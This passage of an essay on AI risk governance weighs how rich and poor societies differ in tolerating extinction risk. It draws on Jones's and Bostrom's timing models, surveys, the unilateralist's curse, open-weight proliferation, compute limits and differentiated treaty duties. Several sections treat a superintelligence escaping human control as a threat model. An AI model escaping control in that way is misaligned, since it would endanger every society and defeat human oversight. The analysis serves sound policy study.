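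If AI raises the poor society's consumption by only 10%, its limit drops to 2.5%, a small fraction of what the rich society would accept for its own tenfold gain. The two limits are equal when the poor society's consumption rises about fourfold, and below that the poor society should be more cautious. Comin and Mestieri's finding that poor countries make less use of new technologies suggests this could happen. At the extreme, an Amish community that wants none of the gain has no reason to accept any risk.

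The same contrast appears if running AI carries a 2% risk of extinction each year. The rich society should never start, but the poor one should run AI for about 13 years and accept a 23% total chance of extinction, provided its own consumption grows by 10% in each of those years.

These results depend quite a lot on γ. With γ at 2 and the same American calibration, the model implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead and so would accept any risk. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly disagree. The results are still strange slightly above that line. A society at a fifth of American consumption would accept a 19% risk for a gain of just 10%, while the rich one would accept only 13% for a tenfold gain, so the reversal disappears. It returns at half of American consumption. Jones fitted the curve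 to Americans, so extending it to people who live on a tenth as much is guesswork.

### The people who die while others wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, has argued that caution also leads to deaths. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure most of what kills them.

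In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence led to medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. The threshold is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

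The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting about nine years. A starting risk of 20% justifies about eight months, and one of 5% no delay at all.

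His later models allow for faster safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In these models, the best course is usually to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. His formula implies that if the starting risk is 50%, people with 50 years left should wait about 11 years and people with 30 left should wait about seven. He adds that a *prioritarian*, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should favour a shorter wait for everyone.

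Decker makes a blunter version of the argument in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describing extinction as the "shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". One of his readers objected that if only people now alive count, bringing their deaths forward is a very big loss. A 20-year-old who dies at launch may lose fifty years of life, even though she would have died eventually. Bostrom avoids this mistake by counting the years that people lose.

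Waiting is also dangerous, because existing AI models stay in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares how much another month of research would reduce future danger with the danger of waiting that month. The delay is worthwhile only if the reduction is larger. Countries with nobody to respond to a cyberattack probably bear more of the danger of waiting than others do. Still, when Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* and corrected an error in the code, he found that some pauses were worthwhile.

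### Discounting and future generations

Bostrom gets his 97% threshold by valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year, but few people plan that way. With a discount rate of 3% a year, his middle value, the threshold in his simple model falls to about 44%. Discounting doesn't always favour caution, though. He finds that if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatient people should want it sooner.

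Bostrom also counts only people who already exist. This *person-affecting* view, as philosophers call it, leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the omission hard to excuse, particularly from Bostrom, who once made future generations central to his work. Häggström also objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concentrates on well-being and neglects what people want, which often includes a future for humanity after their own deaths. He adds that it doesn't address consent. Bostrom replied in a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth and was working out what one strand of a more complicated morality implies.

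That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it leaves little reason to follow the advice. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that, other things being equal, we ought to create people who would have good lives. If so, the loss from extinction is vastly greater than eight billion lives.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the break-even risk. When Jones does this with γ at 2 and AI bringing infinite consumption, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too. I find the second result hard to take seriously as advice, because it depends on AI being the only way anyone could ever get those longer lives.

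### Who gets the cures

Bostrom's claim that the poor should want an early launch assumes that they would share in its benefits, including the cures. He mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets the matter aside as outside his subject.

Suppose the cures reached a poor country 20 years after the launch of superintelligence, roughly the delay for computers and the internet. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, 39% of the people alive there at the launch would die before the cures arrived. With a delay of 40 years, as with electricity, 63% would. Shortening the delay by five years would bring the country the cures as soon as launching five years earlier would, without adding to anyone's risk of extinction. Anyone who wants to hurry superintelligence for the sake of the poor should want to shorten that delay at least as much.

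Average life expectancy can rise even if most people gain nothing. If only 1% of a population received the 1,400-year lives, the average would still rise from 40 years to nearly 54, and Bostrom's simplest test would allow a 25% risk of killing everyone. The other 99% would be taking that risk for no benefit. His more elaborate models give less weight to very long lives, which reduces the problem, but they don't divide the gains by country either.

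One reader on LessWrong thought the most likely bad outcome was a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people and left everyone else permanently at their mercy. Poor societies would have the least protection against that, and Bostrom's comparison of long life with sudden death doesn't account for it. Another reader asked why Bostrom hadn't given proper weight to medical research without superintelligence. He agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. Much of what kills people early in poor countries is already treatable in rich ones, so clinics could provide part of the gain.

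### What people say in surveys

If poorer societies are more willing to take risks, their people might be more hopeful about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries, provides the largest recent face-to-face evidence. Pew asked 28,333 adults outside the United States and 5,023 Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

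| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

A country's income doesn't predict worry about AI very well. Kenyans and Swedes are equally likely to be mainly concerned, and Brazilians are nearly as worried as Americans. But people in richer countries are more likely to have heard of AI. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 47% of Americans, and in Kenya and India fewer than half had heard even a little. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. India's low level of worry is therefore poor evidence that Indians would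 accept a dangerous technology.

The other widely quoted figures suggest more optimism in Asia. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic in the world. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Across all countries surveyed, 52% say that products using AI make them nervous. The full *AI Index Report 2026* credits these figures to the polling company Ipsos, which surveyed 30 countries in 2025, so the Ipsos and Stanford figures are a single piece of evidence.

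Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with separate statements, so the same person could be both nervous and hopeful. Pew made people choose one answer, which may be why its median for "more concerned" was only 34%. Someone who expects a profound change may also dread it.

The samples also differ. Ipsos mostly interviews people online, and in poorer countries online samples overrepresent people who are urban, educated and connected. That probably makes the results too hopeful, because Pew found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Pew interviewed people face to face in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and India. In Indonesia, which was among the optimistic countries in the Ipsos results, Pew found more than twice as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited.

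Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In another Pew survey, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

None of these surveys included a question about what chance of extinction people would accept in return for wealth or long life, and nobody seems to have asked people in Nairobi. Decker believes everyone alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality, while Häggström thinks an ordinary person would find the offer absurd, even at a 1% risk.

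### A different duty or a harder bargain

If a launch carried a 33% chance of extinction and otherwise multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, the poor society in the illustration would want to go ahead and the rich one would want to stop. Someone might conclude that developers owe the poor society less caution, since its people would accept the danger.

AI developers may not impose risk on poor societies on the ground that those societies have less to lose, just as a driver may not speed through a poor neighbourhood for that reason. Developers also have their own reasons for accepting risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would make sense for humanity, so a developer's willingness to launch shouldn't be taken as concern for the poor.

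The mistake is easier to make when risk is measured in money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to an average American. From that he argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI would usually be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. In the illustration, a person in the rich society would pay about 16 times as much as a person in the poor one to avoid the same small risk. An official who added up these sums would give a poor person's death about one-sixteenth the weight of a rich person's.

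The poor society's tolerance for risk also depends on its alternatives. If it could triple its consumption without superintelligence, perhaps with existing AI, the highest risk it should accept for the full tenfold gain would fall from 38% to 20%. If rich countries could provide that safer alternative but haven't, they are in a weak position to cite the poor society's agreement to the higher risk.

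Differing risk tolerance does affect how much one society would have to pay the other to agree on a common rule. At a 33% risk, the rich society would permanently give up as much as 35% of its consumption to prevent the launch. The poor one would agree to prevent it in return for a permanent 38% rise in its own consumption. Because the poor society consumes so little, this would cost the rich one less than 4% of its consumption if the two populations were equal, or about 19% if there were five poor people for every rich one. Both societies would be better off in either case, and the poor one could try to hold out for more.

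The poor society could bargain for money only if the rich society needed its cooperation. A country that can't build superintelligence and hosts no important supplier has little to bargain with, and might get nothing. Whether the rich society would still owe it the money is a question of duty. Wanting a dangerous machine built doesn't seem enough to create that debt, because nobody has a right to have others take such a risk for them. If the rich society owes it anything, the better reason is that its people are poor, and that reason would apply whatever risks they were willing to take.

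## When one society's choice about AI settles the matter for all

If the poor society in that illustration launched superintelligence, the rich one would face the same 33% risk of extinction, even if its people had voted to wait. Launching superintelligence is therefore a *common choice*, meaning one whose result nobody can escape by choosing differently. Many decisions about AI aren't common choices. For example, a country can keep chatbots out of its primary schools whatever its neighbours do.

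### Refusing maize and refusing sulphur

In 2002, when more than two million Zambians were short of food, their government turned away American maize because some of it was genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa called it poison. Officials also feared that farmers would plant the grain, it would cross with local varieties, and European buyers would then reject Zambian crops. Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted milled maize, which nobody could plant. Each government's choice applied only in its own territory, so the three countries didn't have to share one. Within Zambia, the decision applied to everyone, and a hungry family that would gladly have eaten the maize could do little about it.

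The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty in force since 2003, supports refusals like Zambia's. It allows a government to turn down living GM organisms, such as seed, before scientists are certain that they cause harm. Trade agreements limit this freedom. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the European Union had broken trade rules by delaying its approval of GM products. In 2024 a panel under the North American trade agreement ruled against Mexico's restrictions on GM maize in food. Mexico withdrew them, but it has kept more control over planting than over imports, and in 2025 it amended its constitution to ban the planting of GM maize.

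Solar geoengineering would leave no such room for refusal. It means cooling the planet by putting particles such as sulphates high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could do this alone. Nineteen decide against it, one goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost 1°. The other nineteen get the new climate too, and they can't do anything comparable to milling the maize.

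Whether a technology meets the test depends on how far its effects spread, so two products of the same science can differ. An ordinary GM organism passes an altered gene to about half its offspring, but one with a *gene drive* passes it to nearly all of them. If one country released mosquitoes with a gene drive, the gene could spread through a neighboring country's mosquitoes without that country's agreement. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of other people's farmland.

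### Building, using and being exposed

A country's choices about using AI at home mostly affect its own people. One government can let AI mark exams or drive buses while another forbids both. Some uses do harm across borders, as when hackers used AI to steal Mexico's taxpayer records, but countries can agree to outlaw hacking without agreeing on who should use chatbots.

Building frontier AI looks more like geoengineering if a model could escape human control. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that a group of leading scientists met in Venice in 2024 and warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. People in other countries might worry even if the model stayed under control. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, pointed out that a government in command of superintelligence might keep the benefits for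 its own country or political allies. People elsewhere would then have to live with that government's preferences, much as the nineteen nations live with the sulphur.

Most AI development doesn't have effects on that scale. If a Brazilian company sells a bad model for reading chest X-rays, it endangers its customers' patients, but other countries can decline to buy the model.

A society that refuses AI is still exposed to what others build. Each society can therefore mostly decide for itself whether and how to use AI, but societies should decide together whether to build the most dangerous systems.

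Competition complicates this division. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win territorial fights with foragers. The foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change if asked. Every band was free to refuse to farm, but over thousands of years that freedom did little to preserve foraging.

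The use of AI could spread in the same way if the companies and armies that use it defeat those that don't. This wouldn't strictly be a common choice, because a country can still refuse AI if it accepts losing trade or influence, while no sacrifice would let it escape the altered climate. But if those losses became large enough, the difference would mean little to a poor country.

### Which kind of public good AI safety is

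Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine how much everyone gets. An article in the magazine Resources illustrates the three main types.

Deflecting an asteroid takes a *best single effort*. One capable country could save everyone, and would have good reason to even if nobody helped. Eradicating smallpox was a *weakest-link good*, one whose level for everyone depends on whoever does least to provide it. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease could have spread again. Limiting climate change depends on *total effort*, because all countries' emissions add up.

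Barrett's own table, which AI Impacts reproduces, has two more types. *Mutual restraint* means countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and *coordination* means they all do something the same way, such as measuring time. The table lists geoengineering as a best single effort. A country that can supply it alone can also impose it on people who don't want a cooler planet.

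Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the three main types to AI. They treat technical breakthroughs as best single efforts and the joint development of safety standards as total effort. They consider safety a weakest-link good wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, because an unsafe system in one place could endanger everyone. That seems too broad for the gravest dangers. In a country that uses AI but doesn't develop it, a careless hospital can hurt its patients, but it has no superintelligence to lose control of. The division below separates the parts of AI safety more finely.

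| Part of AI safety | Closest type | Who has to take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovering how to keep superintelligence under control | Best single effort | One successful research team |
| Not building superintelligence before then | Mutual restraint, with a weakest link | Everyone able to build it |
| Keeping dangerous models from thieves | Weakest link | Everyone who holds one |
| Finding and reporting flaws in models already in use | Total effort | As many people as possible |
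| Using the same safety tests | Coordination | Enough developers and regulators to make the tests standard |

A discovery protects people only if developers use it, just as a smallpox vaccine did nothing for a town that hadn't received it. So even the best single effort leaves a weakest-link problem. Sharing the discovery may also be difficult. Blomquist and colleagues note that research on how models work can make them more capable as well as safer, which gives rivals a reason not to share their findings.

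The incentives are also worse than they were for smallpox. Once every other country was eliminating the disease, the last one had strong reasons to join in, but if everyone else stops building AI, the last developer has the market to itself. As with smallpox eradication, one failure is enough to defeat restraint over superintelligence, and the incentive to cheat is even stronger than the one that has held up action on climate change. Rwanda isn't yet a country whose failure would have this effect, but it could become one if a company moved its data centres there to escape rules elsewhere.

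We risk calling anything we approve of a public good. In a *Book Review* of *Why Cooperate?*, Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett does this with bans on therapeutic cloning, since many people have no informed opinion on the matter and some patients would lose from a ban. Anomaly wants to separate outcomes that people collectively desire from those that some moral theory deems desirable. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but a world permanently without superintelligence doesn't have such wide appeal, since many patients and latecomer countries might want what superintelligence could provide. A rule against building it until somebody can control it therefore has a better claim to be a public good than a rule against ever building it.

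### The unilateralist's curse

Separate decisions can go wrong even when every developer is well-meaning and careful. Suppose several developers each want what is best for humanity, and each will launch only if it estimates that the benefits exceed the harm. Their estimates contain random errors. If the project is harmful, most of them will realise this, but the more developers there are, the more likely at least one will be optimistic enough to launch. Since one launch is enough to affect everyone, the most optimistic developer decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

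If each of *n* independent actors wrongly proceeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of actors | Each errs with probability 10% | Each errs with probability 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

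In other words, twenty careful actors who are each right nine times out of ten will probably produce a disaster between them.

The formula assumes that actors make their mistakes independently, which AI companies probably don't. They hire from the same universities, read the same research and face similar pressure from investors. If twenty companies fell into five groups whose members always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong launch would be 41% rather than 88%. On the other hand, the model leaves out money and rivalry, which raise *p*. A company that expects to profit from a launch is more likely to misjudge it, and one that sees a competitor preparing to launch may lower its standards.

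Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Actors can share their evidence, though they may still disagree afterwards. They can also hold a majority vote and accept the result. With five actors and a 10% error rate, a harmful project would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. A vote gives much less protection if the actors share a bias.

Even without communicating, each actor can also demand stronger evidence than it would if it were alone. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, two actors should each proceed only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four actors only if it is at least one standard deviation above. A company that thinks its model is safe should therefore ask why its competitors have held back.

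A vote limited to those able to launch the project leaves out countries that could have developed the technology but never tried because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the builders of superintelligence would therefore be skewed toward people who thought it worth building.

### How three months can turn a few actors into hundreds

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was doing more harm than proliferation would. After that, anyone who bought the magazine could learn how the bomb worked, although few readers could have obtained the materials to build one.

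Open-weight models can increase the number of actors in a similar way. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best of them with closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

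Other measures give broadly similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag at three months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated it at about 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Public scores may therefore understate the lag, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

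Suppose two companies develop a model that would be dangerous if anyone let it act without supervision, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 2%. If somebody publishes an equivalent model three months later and 100 organisations run it with the same error rate, the chance rises to 63%, even if the original companies make no mistakes.

Hardware limits how many actors there can be. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, needs 64 or more specialised chips, so most people who download the model can't run it. Even those who can run a model may not be able to build a more powerful one. The actors are more plausibly hundreds of organisations than eight billion people, but the table shows that hundreds are plenty.

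The lag may not stay at three months, and perhaps nobody will publish a dangerous model. But a developer who publishes a model makes the choice for every society, because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. A rule that restricted only the training of new models would leave that choice to whichever developer was most optimistic about openness.

### The case for binding everyone

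The argument for a single rule on superintelligence is that a system that escaped control would endanger every society, including those that chose not to build one, and that separate decisions make a mistaken launch more likely. If a common rule would reduce that likelihood without doing comparable harm, it should bind everyone who could build such a system.

The claim that every society would be in danger depends on the technical argument that Häggström defends. Someone who thinks humans will always be able to switch off a superintelligence has less reason to want a binding rule, although AI Impacts' worry about a government that keeps the benefits for itself would still apply.

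A society can safely abstain from AI only if it can be defended against AI built elsewhere. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them until ships improved. Defences that worked against any hostile AI would let each society make its own choice. No such defences exist, and most low-income countries lack even a recognised team for responding to ordinary cyberattacks.

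The claim about separate decisions is mathematically the strongest of the three, but it applies only if launching would be a mistake. If the system were safe and beneficial, more actors would help, because it would matter less if some were too timid.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They base this duty on the right to life in human rights law and the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours remain disputed. The Cartagena Protocol also relies on precaution, and it lets a cautious country protect itself by refusing a shipment of genetically modified organisms. Refusing imports wouldn't protect a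 country from another's superintelligence, so for most states the duty would consist largely of persuading those building it to reduce the risk.

### The case against one rule

The most obvious objection to a worldwide rule is that it would override some decisions of peoples who are entitled to govern themselves. But a government that builds something capable of killing its neighbours is deciding for them as well as for itself. Self-determination supports letting each society decide how to use AI, without giving builders a right to endanger other societies.

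The objection has more force when it comes from countries that don't build AI. Blomquist and colleagues report complaints that apparently neutral climate rules have worked as economic control, and that some treaties make every state equally responsible for a problem that a few created. A rule that froze AI development today would leave the United States and China far ahead. Calling AI safety everyone's job could also help the leading companies avoid blame. These are good reasons to distribute a rule's burdens carefully, but they don't show that latecomers would be safer without one.

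Another objection is that countries learn from each other's policies. According to Blomquist and colleagues, nuclear safety began with national regulation, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to American reforms that later contributed to international standards. If the whole world had used one reactor design and one set of rules, regulators would have had less to compare. Similarly, one country can try using AI in schools or courts while others watch the results. But countries can learn from a failure only if people survive it, so they could not learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone.

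A common rule could also be wrong. If it delayed a safe superintelligence, people would die of diseases that the superintelligence might have cured. The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes, because a single actor can block a good project when everyone has to agree. Suppose twenty governments each had a veto over a safe superintelligence, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one would block it is again 88%. This is a reason not to read "strong public buy-in" as requiring every country's approval.

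Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly favour their advice to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* centres its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may simply remember the mavericks who turned out to be right. The historical record also can't include a unilateral act that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. We can learn very little about superintelligence from Ellsberg's success, though it is some evidence about leaks.

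The most serious objection is that whoever enforces the rule could become a worldwide totalitarian state. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a state could be far more stable than past ones because there would be no freer country for its rulers to compete with or for its subjects to learn from or flee to. It could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Only extinction would be harder to reverse, so a rule that slightly reduced the risk of extinction but made such a state likely would not be worth adopting.

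### Whether humanity could choose at all

People in this debate assume that humanity can make a common choice, but Assadi doubts that we can take this for granted. He considers what he calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He finds it hard to see how we could avoid one without a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that societies can ignore their competitors.

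The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least as high as the chance that all three are missing. If someone thinks there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that strong coordination is missing too, and an 80% chance that strong defences are missing as well, they should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 28% or more. For the result to fall below 5%, the chances at each step would have to average about 37%. Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers, but he argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the three before they can dismiss the possibility.

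He does give examples of coordination without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They policed the system themselves. Countries also restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Alanya's fishers could see who was in the wrong spot, but governments checking on AI would have to trust software and hardware that their rivals might have tampered with. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The code had to look legitimate to expert reviewers while secretly passing fake warheads as real. The winning program could be fooled into accepting an object with very little nuclear material.

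Assadi thinks advanced AI might make a lasting choice possible, because AI systems could enforce rules and preserve their goals indefinitely. He would count humanity as having chosen its future if "some group of humans" decided what those goals should be. This standard is much weaker than the all-affected principle, because a dozen executives could meet it and everyone else would have to live with their decision permanently.

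### A narrow rule on building

The objections about learning and tyranny weaken as the rule narrows. Assadi suggests that encouraging states to coordinate may be more promising than creating a world government, and scientists have managed something similar among themselves. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They did this without a world police force, although they had less money at stake than AI companies do.

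*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind for AI. It would set national and international limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run a single model, with security features in the chips to verify compliance. Companies and countries could go on developing AI below the limits, which Aguirre thinks would provide nearly all the benefits people really want. Under such a rule, Kenya could put AI tutors in every school, Sweden could ban them, and an Amish community could go on refusing them. A later draft agreement to halt superintelligence also relies on compute limits.

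However, the rule could constrain a hospital or ministry that uses AI without building it, because Aguirre would restrict how fast a model may run as well as how much computation goes into training it. The rule also wouldn't protect anyone from competition, since AI within these limits could still be transformative, and a country that refused it might come under the same pressure as the foragers.

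A limit would also be hard to keep in the same place. In early 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best models, Aguirre wanted to stop systems significantly more capable than those. By September 2026, Mozilla estimated that closed models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours. Imposing the 2024 limit now might take away tools that users depend on, though it would have taken none from them then. As developers learn to get more from the same amount of computation, governments would also have to keep lowering the limit to prevent the same danger, which would bring it closer to ordinary products.

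Somebody would therefore need the power to revise the rule. An expiry date would protect people from a mistaken or oppressive rule, because the rule would lapse unless governments renewed it. But if renewal required every government to agree, one overoptimistic government could end the rule's protection for all the others. Renewal by majority would avoid that, but it would bind governments that had voted to let the rule lapse.

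## Common rules with different duties in climate, ozone and nuclear treaties

A rule that binds every country can require different things of each. If governments agreed to ban building superintelligence until someone can control it, the United States would have to restrain some of its richest companies, while Rwanda might only have to pass a law and file a yearly report. Treaties on other dangers have often divided the work unequally, under the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*. All states share a duty, but what each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means.

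The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" became prominent with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Principle 7 gives two reasons why developed countries should carry more of the burden: the pressure their societies put on the environment, and the technology and money they have. Philosophers discuss a third possible reason, that some countries have benefited from whatever caused the problem. All three reasons mostly apply to the same rich industrial countries in the case of climate change, but with AI, different reasons often apply to different countries.

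### Causing, benefiting and being able to pay

The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. If a country has gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on other countries without their consent, those countries may demand that it carry extra burdens at least as large as the advantage. Industrial countries got rich by burning coal and oil, which also warmed the climate for the rest of the world.

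One objection is that poor countries also gained from the medicines and machines that industry made possible. Shue replies that they paid for most of these, often with borrowed money. Another objection is that nobody in 1850 knew about global warming. Shue thinks this confuses punishment with responsibility, since we can fairly expect people to clean up a mess they made by accident, even though punishing them for it would be unfair. AI developers can't plead ignorance, since the heads of several leading companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction.

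Another objection is that the Victorian factory owner is dead and people today have no connection to what he did. Shue answers that a baby born in Belgium in 1975 had far better prospects than one born in Bangladesh, largely because earlier Belgians had industrialised, so Belgians today are connected to what their ancestors did. Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, points out that this replaces one principle with another. A Belgian born in 1975 didn't pollute in 1850, so a rule that polluters should pay doesn't apply to her. A rule that beneficiaries should pay might, but Caney regards it as abandoning the polluter-pays approach, not revising it.

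Caney also doubts that she benefited. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and without the Industrial Revolution Belgian couples would have met and had children at different times. This woman would never have existed, so we can't say that industry made her better off than she would otherwise have been. Caney considers treating the country as the polluter instead, since Britain, for example, existed in 1850 and still does.

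These puzzles don't arise for AI for now, because most of the people who built frontier models are alive and nearly everyone who uses the models was born before they were built. Caney's question of who the polluter is still applies, and his candidates are individuals, companies, states and international institutions. OpenAI's investors and customers pay if the duty falls on the company, while every American taxpayer pays if it falls on the United States.

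Ability to pay is a different kind of reason for unequal duties, because it applies even to problems that nobody caused, such as an approaching asteroid. Shue imagines three parties with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 who must all contribute to a common project. A flat rate of one-third would leave the poorest with $600 where survival costs $750, even though the rate looks fair. If the richest paid the poorest's $300 share instead, its own rate would rise from 33% to about 37%.

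Shue adds that people who lack necessities shouldn't have to make sacrifices for a problem that mainly worries people who have plenty. That would be like asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising him a meal. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, made a related point about AI at a UN meeting. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. Many of the organisation's members have more urgent problems than superintelligence.

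The three grounds come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Caused the danger | Benefited | Able to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company in a poor country publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Yes | A little | No |
| A rich country uses AI heavily but trains no frontier models | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| A rich country has refused AI altogether | No | No | Yes |
| Hospitals in a poor country depend on AI built abroad | No | Yes | No |

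The poor country with the reckless company is the hardest of these cases. Caney (2009) gives the polluter-pays principle an important but limited role and also considers ability to pay. Knight, in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's combined view asks very little of poor people even when they created the costs, and that it doesn't separate emissions that are easy to avoid from those that are hard to avoid. Both objections apply here. Keeping a model's weights private is easy, so poverty is a weak excuse for publishing them. But the country may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards, in which case richer countries have to pay.

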